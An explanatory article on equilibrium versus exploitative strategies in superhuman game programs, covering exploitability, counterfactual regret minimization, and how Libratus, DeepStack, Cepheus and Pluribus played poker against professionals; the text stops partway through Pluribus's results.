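# Equilibrium and exploitative play by superhuman game programs against weaker opponents

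## Equilibrium, best response and exploitability

A game-playing program can choose its moves by equilibrium play or exploitative play. An equilibrium program follows a plan that no opponent can beat on average, and uses it against every opponent. An exploitative program looks for one opponent's habits and errors and departs from the equilibrium to profit from them. This can earn much more against that opponent, but it can also lose if the program has misjudged the opponent or the opponent changes.

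The choice between equilibrium and exploitative play matters most for a program that is far stronger than its opponent, because a weak opponent makes the most errors. Developers of the best-known programs have mostly chosen equilibrium play. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the poker program Pluribus, list checkers, chess, Go and two forms of two-player poker as games in which programs had surpassed humans. They write that in every case the developers tried to approximate an equilibrium rather than detect and exploit an opponent's weaknesses.

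### The definitions

In a zero-sum game, whatever one side wins, the other loses. A strategy gives the probability of each action in every situation a player can face. It usually includes chance. In poker, for example, a player might raise with a certain hand 30% of the time and call with it 70% of the time.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Every finite game has at least one. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's average result is the same in every equilibrium. This result is the value of the game for that player, who can guarantee at least this much on average whatever the opponent does. If the rules favour one seat, the value is positive for that seat and negative by the same amount for the other, so the value is zero overall when players alternate seats.

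A best response is the strategy that earns the most against one given opponent strategy. It is chosen on the assumption that the opponent won't change strategy, with no safeguard in case they do.

Two quantities measure what a strategy can win and what it can lose. Write u(σ, τ) for the average payoff to a player who uses strategy σ against an opponent who uses τ, and v for the value of the game to that player. Gain, as Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025), in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, define it, is what a strategy earns against a particular opponent above the value of the game:

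gain of σ against τ = u(σ, τ) − v

Exploitability is how far below the value a strategy falls against its worst-case opponent. In the form that Johanson (2016), in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, uses, it is

exploitability of σ = v − (the lowest value of u(σ, τ) over all opponent strategies τ)

Unlike gain, exploitability depends only on the strategy, not on the opponent. A safe strategy has an exploitability of zero, so it guarantees at least the value of the game. An ε-safe strategy can fall short of that value by at most ε.

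### Rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who favours rock

In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The equilibrium strategy is to play rock, paper and scissors with probability 1/3 each, and the value of the game is 0. An opponent might instead play rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%.

Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The equilibrium strategy earns an average of 0 per round, since each of the opponent's throws wins, loses and ties equally often against it. Always playing paper wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25 per round. Always playing rock would earn 0 and always playing scissors would lose 0.25, so always playing paper is the best response and the opponent's strategy is exploitable for 0.25.

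Always-paper is itself exploitable for 1, the maximum loss in this game, because an opponent who switches to scissors wins every round. Its expected payoff is the opponent's probability of playing rock minus the probability of playing scissors, so it loses on average once the opponent plays scissors more often than rock. A program would choose always-paper based on an opponent model, which is an estimate of the opponent's strategy, usually made from observed play. If the opponent switches to scissors and the model is not updated, the program keeps playing paper and loses.

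A player can also mix the two approaches by secretly following always-paper with probability w in each round and the equilibrium strategy otherwise. The gain against the rock-heavy opponent is then 0.25w and the exploitability is w. At w = 0.2, the player earns 0.05 per round and has an exploitability of 0.2. The exploitability is four times the gain for any value of w. Larger games can allow more gain for the same exploitability. Johanson notes that the trade-off there need not be linear, and methods such as restricted Nash response search for counter-strategies that win a lot for a small increase in exploitability.

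### Why the guarantee needs two players and zero-sum payoffs

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy is safe because no reply to it earns the opponent more than the equilibrium reply does. The opponent's winnings are the player's losses, so no reply can push the player below the value of the game.

The argument fails without zero-sum payoffs, because an opponent may have a move that lowers both players' payoffs. Equilibrium ensures only that the opponent cannot gain by deviating, and a careless or spiteful opponent may make the harmful move anyway. The argument also fails with three or more players, even if the payoffs sum to zero. The definition of equilibrium considers only one player changing strategy alone, but two opponents can change together, and one opponent's blunder can help another opponent and hurt the player.

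Choosing which equilibrium to play can also be difficult. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road have one equilibrium in which both keep left and another in which both keep right. If each driver works out an equilibrium separately, they may pick different ones and collide. Brown and Sandholm point out that two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem, because strategies from different equilibria always form an equilibrium when combined.

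### Texas hold'em

Much of the evidence about exploitation comes from Texas hold'em poker. Each hand starts with two forced bets, the small blind and the big blind. Each player receives two private cards, and the dealer then turns up five shared cards in stages of three, one and one. Players bet after the private deal and after each stage. A player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise. If nobody folds, the best five-card hand wins the pot.

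"Heads-up" means that two people play. In limit hold'em, the rules fix the size of the bets and cap the number of raises. In no-limit hold'em, players may bet any amount up to their whole stack of chips, and the standard research format gives each player 200 big blinds at the start of every hand. Johanson counts about 10^13 strategically distinct decision points in heads-up limit and about 10^160 in the no-limit game that researchers play. Programs for the larger game usually rely on abstraction, which means solving a smaller version of the game made by grouping similar situations and actions.

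The usual measure of results is mbb/g, thousandths of a big blind won per hand.

### Which mistakes equilibrium play punishes

In rock-paper-scissors, every strategy breaks even against the equilibrium strategy, including playing rock every time. In poker, some mistakes do lose money against equilibrium play. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) separates two types of error. An "EV mistake" (EV stands for expected value) is an action that a perfect player would never take and that loses money even against equilibrium play, such as folding a pair of aces before any shared cards appear. A "frequency mistake" is taking an equilibrium action too often or too rarely, such as always bluffing with a hand that an equilibrium player bluffs occasionally.

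Frequency mistakes lose nothing on average against equilibrium play. If an equilibrium strategy mixes calling and raising, the two must earn the same on average against the equilibrium opponent, because otherwise the player would gain by dropping the worse one. Changing the proportions therefore leaves the average result the same. EV mistakes are gifts, meaning that they lose the opponent something even against equilibrium play, and a formal theory describes how much a player can safely stake on them.

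In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) isolated frequency mistakes using Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker with six cards and two betting rounds, for which a computer can find the equilibrium almost exactly. They built twelve flawed opponents by distorting the equilibrium strategy's probabilities only at the points where it already mixed between actions. The equilibrium strategy earned almost nothing from any of them, between −0.047 and +0.041 big blinds per hand. The most distorted opponent, a "maniac" that raised far too often, was exploitable for 1.26 big blinds per hand. Equilibrium play took 0.018 from it, while StratFormer, a program trained to recognise and exploit opponents, took 0.839. However, StratFormer earned less than the equilibrium strategy against four of the twelve opponents, all of them only mildly distorted, and it gave up about 0.05 per hand against the equilibrium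 strategy itself.

Real opponents make both types of error, so equilibrium play wins something from them. How much it leaves behind shows in matches of heads-up limit hold'em that Billings, Burch and colleagues, in *Approximating Game-Theoretic Optimal Strategies for Full-scale Poker*, reported in 2003. Their program PsOpti1 approximated an equilibrium and did no opponent modelling. Aadapti was a simple program that slowly learned an opponent's patterns. PsOpti1 was clearly the stronger of the two and beat Aadapti by 251 mbb/g. Against very bad opponents the order reversed:

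| Opponent | Won by PsOpti1 (mbb/g) | Won by Aadapti (mbb/g) | Opponent's exploitability (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always calls | 546 | 905 | 1,163 |
| Always raises | 635 | 2,615 | 3,698 |

PsOpti1 won a little under half of the maximum available from the opponent who always called and about a sixth of the maximum from the one who always raised, based on Johanson's exploitability figures. Aadapti won more than 70% of the maximum from each. These opponents are extreme, and their habits are about as easy to learn as possible, so the matches provide little evidence of how an adaptive program would do against a weak human.

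A match against an equilibrium program can also understate how exploitable a weak player is. Provost and colleagues had general-purpose language models play heads-up no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that approximates an equilibrium and does not adjust to opponents. The best model they tested by March 2026 lost 160 mbb/g, which reflects only expected-value mistakes. The models also mixed their actions much less than equilibrium play requires, so the researchers judge them likely to be highly exploitable. An opponent that modelled their play would probably win considerably more.

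### Counterfactual regret minimization

Most strong poker programs compute their strategies with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in 2007 in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. CFR uses self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself or its earlier versions. Both sides begin by acting at random. On each pass through the game, the algorithm calculates how much more each action at a decision point would have earned than the current strategy did, and weights the difference by the chance that the cards and the opponent's actions would lead to that point. It adds the result to a running total called the action's regret. On the next pass, it plays each action in proportion to its positive regret. If raising has a regret of 30, calling 10 and folding −5, the program raises three times in four, calls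 once in four and never folds. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that keeping these local regrets small keeps each player's overall regret small. By a known result for two-player zero-sum games, if both players' average regret is below ε, their average strategies over all the passes form an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player could gain more than 2ε by changing strategy alone. CFR uses no data about a real opponent. According to Brown and Sandholm, every competitive hold'em program from at least the six years before 2019 used some variant of it.

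### What an exploitability figure means

In two-player poker, someone who folds every hand loses half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other. The average loss is 750 thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g), a useful benchmark for poor play. Professionals aim to win at least 50 mbb/g from weaker opponents.

Cepheus, a program from the University of Alberta, is exploitable for 0.986 mbb/g at heads-up limit hold'em. Its developers announced it in 2015, and *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes it more fully. They computed its strategy with CFR+, a variant of CFR in which regrets never fall below zero, so an action that did badly early on is used again as soon as it does well. The computation made 1,579 passes through the game and took 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 machines. It also showed that the value of the game to the dealer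 is between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/g under perfect play, which is why serious matches alternate the seats.

Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially solved" in a statistical sense. If someone played the perfect counter to Cepheus without error for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, they would play about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over that lifetime has a standard error of about 0.64 mbb/g. To have a 95% chance of finishing ahead, the player would need an edge of about 1.64 standard errors, or roughly 1 mbb/g. The perfect counter's edge against Cepheus is just below that threshold.

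Cepheus also let researchers measure how much an essentially perfect equilibrium strategy wins from flawed ones. Bowling and colleagues played it against earlier University of Alberta programs, including Polaris, which was built to play professionals, and Hyperborean, the university's entry in the annual computer poker competition. CFR-BR was the closest approximation to equilibrium before Cepheus.

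| Program | Exploitability (mbb/g) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2007 | 275.9 | 26.2 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 |

Cepheus won less than a tenth of what a best response would have won from Polaris, and less than a twentieth of what one would have won from Hyperborean 2009. Hyperborean 2009 was by far the most exploitable of the four programs, yet it lost less to Cepheus than Polaris did, so match results are a poor guide to how exploitable a strategy is.

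Humans lost more heavily. Visitors to a public website played more than 3.5 million hands against Cepheus and lost an average of 169.9 mbb/g, though most left before finishing a single 100-hand match. Bowling and colleagues took the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands, ranked them on half of their hands and measured their results on the other half to avoid mistaking luck for skill. The bottom fifth lost 225 mbb/g and the top fifth lost 87. Even the better players made enough errors for Cepheus, which had no model of them, to win well over the professional's 50 mbb/g.

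Exploitability is an upper limit on what an opponent can win, and reaching it requires complete knowledge of the strategy. An opponent who has to learn the strategy from play sees a limited number of hands and often doesn't see the losing cards. The least exploitable program of 2010 could lose up to 135 mbb/g, but Johanson thought an opponent was unlikely to win that much without having the full strategy in advance.

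## Libratus: beating professionals without modelling them

In January 2017 Libratus became the first program to beat top professionals at heads-up no-limit hold'em. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built it at Carnegie Mellon University to play as close to equilibrium as they could. In a public question session, they said that it kept no statistics on its opponents and never looked at their cards, even when a hand ended with the cards face up (Sandholm and Brown, 2017, *Science AMA Series*). They had also agreed not to use the time an opponent took to act, although the humans could time Libratus.

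Four specialists in the heads-up game, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou, played 120,000 hands against Libratus over 20 days. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and they split a further $120,000 according to how much better each did than the worst of the four, so they had reason to keep trying even if the team was losing. Libratus won by 147 mbb/g, about three times what professionals aim to win from weaker players, and beat all four individually. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* gives a p-value of 0.0002 if the hands are treated as independent. They weren't strictly independent, because both sides adapted during the match, but the margin is large for so many hands.

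Sandholm and Brown attributed Libratus's advantage partly to bet sizes. People usually bet between half the pot and the whole pot and can manage only one or two sizes at a time. Libratus could balance ten sizes, from a tenth of the pot to twenty times the pot.

### The blueprint

Libratus had three parts: a strategy computed before the match, a solver that worked during each hand, and a program that repaired the strategy overnight. The first, which Brown and Sandholm call the blueprint, is an approximate equilibrium for an abstraction of the game. The abstraction includes only some bet sizes, mostly simple fractions and multiples of the pot, so a bet of $101 might count as $100. It keeps every hand separate in the first two betting rounds. In the third round it sorts 55 million possible hands into 2.5 million groups, and in the fourth it sorts 2.4 billion into 1.25 million.

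Brown and Sandholm report in *Libratus*, a short description of the system, that the abstraction left about 10^12 decision points. They solved it with a form of counterfactual regret minimization that samples part of the game on each pass rather than all of it. Skipping most of the actions with very negative regret made the computation about three times faster. The blueprint still took about 6 million core hours (a core hour is one processor core running for an hour).

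Libratus generally followed the blueprint in the first two rounds. In the last two, it used the blueprint only to estimate how much each hand was worth, and computed its actual strategy during the game.

### Solving the rest of a hand

When play reached the third betting round, Libratus built a more detailed model of the rest of the hand, without grouping cards, and solved it. Unlike a chess program, a poker program can't analyse a position without taking into account how it arose, because the right play depends on which hidden cards the opponent would have played this way, and that depends on how much the opponent could have won with those cards by playing differently.

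*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates the problem with a coin game. Only Player 1 sees how a fair coin lands. Player 1 can sell the coin, which on average earns 50 cents if it landed heads and loses 50 cents if it landed tails. Otherwise Player 2 guesses how it landed, and Player 1 loses a dollar if the guess is right and wins a dollar if it is wrong.

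Player 2 does best by guessing heads 25% of the time and tails 75%. Player 1 then earns the same from playing on as from selling, whichever side the coin lands on, and averages zero. If the two sale prices were swapped, Player 2 should guess heads 75% of the time instead, even though the guessing game itself would be the same.

Earlier programs solved the rest of a hand by assuming that the opponent had followed the blueprint up to that point. Brown and Sandholm call this unsafe subgame solving, where a subgame is the part of the game that remains. Suppose that in the blueprint Player 1 plays on three-quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. Heads is then more likely than tails whenever Player 1 plays on, so the unsafe method has Player 2 guess heads every time. Player 1 can respond by always selling with heads and always playing on with tails, which earns an average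 of 75 cents.

Safe subgame solving lets Player 1 look at the coin and then either enter the guessing game or take a fixed alternative payoff, equal to what that side of the coin would earn against Player 2's blueprint strategy. In the example, this payoff is zero for heads and 50 cents for tails. Always guessing heads is now a poor solution, because Player 1 would take the fixed payoff with heads and enter with tails, earning a dollar instead of 50 cents. The solver looks for a strategy that leaves Player 1 no better off with either side than against the blueprint. The blueprint itself meets that condition, so a solution always exists, and any solution is no more exploitable than the blueprint. "Safe" has a narrower meaning here than in "safe strategy", because the method only preserves the blueprint's protection, which may be less than the value of the game.

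Libratus relaxed the condition by taking account of gifts. In the coin game, a player who plays on with heads has an expected payoff of zero against the blueprint, but could have sold the coin for 50 cents. The solver can add this 50-cent gift to the alternative payoff for heads without making playing on more profitable than selling. Player 2 previously had to guess heads at least half the time, but can now guess it as little as 25% of the time, which is the best strategy.

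In poker, a two and a seven of different suits is the worst starting hand, and a good player folds it at once. Libratus could let that hand do slightly better in the later rounds and defend more strongly against hands that a good opponent would still hold. Sandholm, in *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning*, describes this as giving back to opponents what they have lost through mistakes. Libratus thus used those mistakes to improve its defence against sound play, not to exploit the player who had made them.

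Libratus also used estimates for the alternative payoffs. Earlier safe methods had used guaranteed upper limits, which made them so cautious that they lost to unsafe methods in direct play. With estimates, the solution can be more exploitable than the blueprint, but Brown and Sandholm proved that if no estimate is wrong by more than Δ, the solution's exploitability is at most 2Δ above that of the best strategy available for those subgames. A crude blueprint can still give good estimates. In a two-round version of hold'em, they solved an abstraction 0.02% of the size of the full game. One player's strategy from it would lose 112 mbb/g to a perfect opponent, yet the game's value in the abstraction was 35 mbb/g, close to the true value of about 37.

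Libratus re-solved the rest of the game after each later bet by the opponent, using the exact bet size, a method Brown and Sandholm call nested subgame solving. Older programs rounded the bet to the nearest size in their abstraction, although the correct reply to a $150 bet may be quite different from the reply to $100 or $200. In a small poker game where the program's abstraction lacked one of three bet sizes, rounding produced an exploitability of 1,465 mbb/g. Nested safe solving reduced it to 119 and nested unsafe solving to 148. Libratus also changed its own bet sizes by a random amount of up to 8% from hand to hand, so its opponents kept facing sizes they hadn't studied.

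### Safe and unsafe solving compared

Brown and Sandholm measured the benefit of solving during play in three reduced versions of hold'em, small enough for a computer to calculate exploitability exactly. These are their results with the most detailed blueprint for each game:

| Method | Small two-round game (mbb/g) | Large two-round game (mbb/g) | Three-round game (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 9.1 | 41.4 | 346 |
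| Unsafe solving | 0.55 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Safe solving, guaranteed limits | 4.1 | 18.8 | 234 |
| Safe solving, estimated payoffs | 2.3 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

(Their later article on Libratus prints figures ten times higher for the small game, in the same proportions.)

Unsafe solving gave the best result in the small game but made the strategy for the large two-round game almost ten times as exploitable. This failure would have been hard to predict, because unsafe solving had cut exploitability by about three-quarters when used with coarser blueprints for the same game. Safe solving helped in every case. In the three-round game, the version with strict guarantees helped much less than the versions that relied on estimates, so most of the improvement there came from using estimates.

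Libratus used unsafe solving at one point in each hand, when play first reached the third round, because the method often works well and needs less information from the blueprint. At that step, it assumed that its opponents had played as the blueprint would.

### Overnight repairs

Libratus still rounded its opponents' bets in the first two rounds, so the professionals could look for sizes that it handled badly. Each day it identified the first-round bet sizes that the four players together used most, and measured how far each was from the nearest size in the blueprint. It then chose three sizes and computed replies to them, because its developers had found that it could typically do three with reasonable accuracy in 24 hours. Libratus added a new reply to the blueprint if the computation had converged well enough by morning. These repairs used about 3 million core hours, half as many as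 the original blueprint.

The professionals' bets determined where Libratus did this extra work, but it computed its replies with the same kind of equilibrium calculation as the rest of its strategy, regardless of which hands a particular player tended to hold when making the bet. A repair prompted by Kim's bets therefore worked equally well against Les, or against someone Libratus had never played. By probing repeatedly, the professionals revealed which of its many small gaps mattered, and so helped it move closer to equilibrium.

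Libratus also used a riskier kind of repair. The right reply to a bet depends on which hands the opponent bets that way. In the more cautious repair, the simulated opponent could choose between the new bet size and a default size, so the computed reply allowed for a player who uses different sizes with different hands. In the riskier repair, the simulated opponent could bet only the new size, so the reply suited a player who habitually bets that amount. A player who saved that size for very strong hands could profit from the reply.

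Brown and Sandholm say this second kind of repair can be viewed as "more risky and even exploitative". Libratus used it only when an opponent bet that size most of the time. This condition amounts to a very small opponent model containing a single frequency. Their article gives no separate result for either kind of repair, so it isn't possible to say how much of the 147 mbb/g came from the repairs.

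### The argument against exploiting an opponent

Brown and Sandholm say they avoid exploitation because a player who tries to exploit an opponent becomes exploitable. If an opponent folds too often, the natural response is to bluff more than an equilibrium player would, but the extra bluffs lose money once the opponent notices and calls more. An opponent might even fold too often in small pots to encourage bluffs, and then call in a large one. Spice (2017) reports in *Carnegie Mellon Reveals Inner Workings of Victorious AI* that Sandholm was concerned about an opponent who shifts strategy. Sandholm says elsewhere that an exploitative strategy is specific to one opponent, while Libratus's repairs were universal.

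Their position exempts a conservative family of exploitation methods, which can profit from mistakes without the usual risk of being exploited in return. They also write that Libratus did not exploit its opponents "to a first approximation", which allows for the riskier repairs.

A test against another program illustrates the trade-off on a small scale. Brown and Sandholm played the blueprint, without any solving during play, against Baby Tartanian8, their own earlier program and the winner of the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The blueprint scored −8 ± 15 mbb/g (95% confidence interval). They then adjusted its strategy for the last two rounds, for example by removing actions it took with very low probability, which are often left over from a computation that stopped too early. The score rose to 18 ± 21 mbb/g. The intervals overlap, so the true improvement could be small.

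Removing rare actions also makes a strategy more predictable and therefore more exploitable. Baby Tartanian8 could not exploit this because it didn't adjust to its opponents, but professionals could. In the full Libratus, Brown and Sandholm left this processing out of the last two rounds and used a more robust form of it in the first two. With nested subgame solving, Libratus still did no worse against Baby Tartanian8, beating it by 63 ± 28.

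### DeepStack

Shortly before the Libratus match, a group from the University of Alberta and two Czech universities reached a similar result with a different method. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes their program, which also approximates an equilibrium and does not model its opponent's habits. It has no blueprint and solves the current situation afresh at every decision. In the first two rounds it looks ahead only to the end of the round, and a neural network trained on millions of randomly generated poker situations estimates what each possible hand would be worth at that point.

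Between decisions, DeepStack keeps two lists. One gives the probability of each hand it could hold, given its own actions so far. The other gives what the opponent could expect to earn with each possible hand, and serves the same purpose as Libratus's alternative payoffs. Neither list has to change when the opponent acts. DeepStack did use an estimate of the opponent's likely cards to speed up its first calculation in each round, and in some cases the theoretical guarantee was lost if that estimate was wrong. Like Libratus's one unsafe step, this shortcut relied on the program's own calculation of how the opponent should have played.

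Thirty-three professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against DeepStack in November and December 2016. DeepStack won 492 mbb/g, or 486 after a statistical correction for luck. Eleven players completed all 3,000 requested hands, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. The year before, a team of professionals had beaten Claudico, a program that relied on abstraction, by 91 mbb/g.

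DeepStack's margin is more than three times that of Libratus, but this doesn't show that DeepStack is the stronger program. Brown and Sandholm point out that DeepStack's opponents were not specialists in the heads-up game. Those opponents also had at most 3,000 hands each to look for weaknesses, while the players who faced Libratus had an average of 30,000 each.

### Local best response

A program's results against people are weak evidence of how exploitable it is, and nobody can calculate the exact exploitability of a strategy for the full no-limit game. Lisý and Bowling (2016) devised a partial substitute, local best response, in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*. This algorithm plays against a program and has full access to the probabilities of the program's actions, but not to its cards.

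At the start of a hand, local best response treats every pair of cards the program could hold as equally likely. After each action by the program, it multiplies the probability of each pair by the chance that the program would take that action with that pair, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the program raises with aces nine times in ten and with a weak hand one time in ten, a raise multiplies the odds of aces against the weak hand by nine. On its turn, local best response calculates the average result of each action it is allowed to consider, assuming that the program may fold at once and that otherwise both sides will only check or call until the end. It then takes the action with the highest average.

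Local best response is a legal way to play poker, so on average it can't win more than a true best response would, and its winnings are a lower bound on exploitability. In Lisý and Bowling's tests, the most successful settings won 4,789 mbb/g from the 2014 version of Hyperborean, 4,020 from Slumbot and 3,302 from Act1, all entries in the annual competition. Folding every hand loses only 750. Most of the losses occurred even when local best response used bet sizes that were in the programs' own abstractions, which suggests that the grouping of cards was the main cause. Libratus and DeepStack both avoid that grouping when they choose actions in the later rounds.

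Against DeepStack the test found nothing. Moravčík and colleagues tried four settings, and local best response lost between 383 and 775 mbb/g.

A win for local best response proves that the program has a weakness of at least that size. A loss proves much less, because local best response can miss weaknesses both within the bets it is allowed and outside them. Lisý and Bowling tested a program that did not group cards but considered only two bets, the size of the pot and all-in. With the same two bets, local best response lost 536 mbb/g to the program, while an exact best response won 90 mbb/g. When Lisý and Bowling allowed local best response 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403 mbb/g from the same program.

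Local best response also tends to bet too early, because it looks only one action ahead. The best possible strategy against an opponent who always calls wins about 50 big blinds a hand. Local best response won nothing when it could only fold or call, 34 big blinds a hand when it could also bet the pot or go all-in from the start, and 49 when it had to wait until the third round to bet.

In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained a program to search for a best response, where Lisý and Bowling's local best response had used a fixed rule. Against a player who acted at random, the trained program found 99% of the available winnings and local best response found 65%. Against a player who always called, local best response found 99% and the trained program 69%, because local best response's assumption about the rest of the hand was exactly right. Either method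 can miss a large weakness, so it makes sense to try more than one.

The test easily found gross faults in the competition programs, so it is good evidence that DeepStack lacks them. It does not set an upper limit on how much DeepStack could lose. Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not prove DeepStack flawless and that finding its flaws would take a more sophisticated search.

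### Whether exploitation would have won more

In the 2017 match, Libratus beat specialists by a wide margin with almost no model of them. No exploitative version of Libratus played, so the match doesn't establish that equilibrium play was the better choice.

The circumstances favoured caution. The professionals had 20 days, a financial reason to outdo one another, and enough skill to find bet sizes that the blueprint handled badly. They would probably have looked just as thoroughly for weaknesses in an opponent model. Specialists also make fewer serious errors than most players, so there was less to gain by targeting those errors.

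Against Baby Tartanian8, by contrast, Libratus may have won far less than it could have. Lisý and Bowling did not test that program but expected it to be highly exploitable, because its developers had simplified its strategy to fit the competition's limit on disk space. Slumbot and Act1, which finished just behind it in 2016, were both exploitable for more than 3,000 mbb/g. If Baby Tartanian8 was about as exploitable, Libratus's win rate of 63 mbb/g was around a fiftieth of the maximum. Exploiting a program that never adapts would also have carried little risk, although finding its weaknesses from play alone might have taken a very large number of hands.

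The argument for equilibrium play is strongest for an exact equilibrium, which can't lose on average. Libratus only approximated one. Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability in small games but not in the full game, so it is unknown how much protection an exploitative version would have given up. In very small games, a program can sometimes get most of the benefits of both equilibrium and exploitative play. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes one that won more from weak opponents than a comparable program without opponent modelling, and came close to breaking even against an equilibrium player in Leduc hold'em.

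Directly comparing Libratus with an exploitative version would have taken many more hands. The p-value for the 2017 match implies a standard error of about 40 mbb/g in Libratus's win rate. If the same professionals had played another 120,000 hands against the exploitative version, only a difference of roughly 110 mbb/g or more between the two win rates would have been statistically significant.

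## Pluribus and Diplomacy: games with more than two players

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, the first program to beat top professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em. Pluribus plays a fixed strategy and, like Libratus, does not adapt to its opponents' habits. With six players, however, it lacks the equilibrium guarantee that justified this choice for Libratus.

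### The Lemonade Stand Game

Brown and Sandholm illustrate the difficulty with the Lemonade Stand Game, which Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder used for a contest between programs (*The Lemonade Stand Game Competition*, 2011). Three sellers simultaneously choose from twelve spots around the shore of an island, numbered like the hours on a clock. Customers walk to the nearest stand, and the sellers' earnings always total $24. If all three spots differ, each seller earns $1 for each step to the next stand clockwise and $1 for each step to the next stand anticlockwise. If two sellers choose the same spot, they earn $6 each and the third earns $12. If all three choose the same spot, they earn $8 each.

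Stands at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock form an equilibrium. Each seller earns $8, and none can earn more by moving alone. Stands at 1, 5 and 9 form another, and stands at 3, 7 and 11 a third. Suppose Alice follows the first equilibrium and sets up at 12, Bob follows the second and sets up at 1, and Candy follows the third and sets up at 11. Alice then has a close neighbour on each side and earns $2, while Bob and Candy earn $11 each.

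Alice can still guarantee herself an average of at least $6 a day, whatever the others do, by picking a spot at random every day. She can't guarantee more, because two opponents on opposite sides of the island hold her to $6 wherever she goes and share the other $18. Her guarantee is a quarter less than an equal share of $8, whereas in a fair two-player zero-sum game she could guarantee an equal share.

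Nine teams entered programs in each of the first two competitions, in 2009 and 2010, and each game lasted 100 days. In an earlier trial, a program that never moved its stand had beaten a variety of sophisticated programs, probably because the others could easily predict its position and set up opposite it. Two of the three stands were on opposite sides of the island in 67.6% of rounds in 2009 and 96.7% in 2010, compared with 22.9% for random play. Zinkevich and colleagues found that the rankings depended on how often a program cooperated in this way and how much it earned while doing so. To do well, a program had to settle on the same equilibrium as a partner, and it could not do this by calculating an equilibrium on its own.

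### The goal for Pluribus

Computing an equilibrium is also harder with more players. No efficient general method is known for two-player games that aren't zero-sum. Three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard, because any two-player game can be turned into one by adding a player who makes no decisions and whose payoff cancels the combined payoff of the other two.

Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed for a program that consistently beats human opponents, including elite professionals, rather than for an equilibrium or any other solution from game theory. Given that goal, match results are the main evidence of success. Exploitability can't replace them, because six-player poker has no single value of the game to measure it from.

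### Self-play and search

Like Libratus, Pluribus begins with a blueprint, which it computed through self-play with a form of counterfactual regret minimization, using no records of human games. This took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, about 1/480 of the core hours used for Libratus's blueprint. With six players, the algorithm no longer guarantees convergence to an equilibrium. It still guarantees that, in the long run, a player's average result during self-play is as good as the best single fixed strategy would have achieved against the same opponents.

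Pluribus follows the blueprint for most of the first betting round and searches for a better strategy after that. Libratus could solve the rest of a hand, but with several players still in, the remaining game is often too large, so Pluribus has to stop its search early and estimate what each position is worth.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why this is risky in a game with hidden information. Suppose a program chooses first, in secret, by looking one move ahead and assuming that the opponent will then play the equilibrium strategy. Rock, paper and scissors all appear to be worth zero, so the program has no reason not to play rock every time. A real opponent could switch to paper and win every round.

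Pluribus avoids this by letting the players change strategy at the point where the search stops. Each player still in the hand, including Pluribus, can choose one of four strategies for the rest of the hand, or a mixture of them. One is the blueprint, and the others are versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. To make the version that folds more, Pluribus multiplies the blueprint's probability of folding by five at every decision and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 50% and raises 30%, this version folds 56%, calls 28% and raises 17%.

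The search treats the choice of continuation as one more move in the game. If Pluribus bluffed too much before the search stopped, the simulated opponents could switch to calling more, and if it bet only strong hands, they could fold more. A lopsided strategy would therefore score badly in the search, so the solution tends to be balanced, mixing strong and weak hands so that opponents can't easily take advantage of it. In an earlier two-player program, Brown and Sandholm had let only the opponent choose a continuation, but this gave the opponent too much power and made the program play too defensively.

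Pluribus also works out what it would do with every hand it could be holding before acting with its actual cards. If a player bets only with the best possible hand, opponents learn to fold whenever that player bets. Planning for all its possible hands together lets Pluribus bet with enough weaker hands that always folding would be a mistake.

Pluribus uses the same four continuations for every opponent, to protect against a range of reactions rather than to model the people at the table. It estimates its opponents' cards by assuming that they have played as it would, the unsafe method that Libratus used at only one step. Pluribus reduces the risk by starting each search at the beginning of the current betting round and letting the opponents' earlier actions in that round vary.

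### Results against professionals

In the main experiment, five professionals at a time played with one copy of Pluribus. Thirteen professionals played 10,000 hands over 12 days. Each kept the same alias throughout, so the others could track their tendencies, and the professionals knew which player was Pluribus. They shared $50,000 according to their results.

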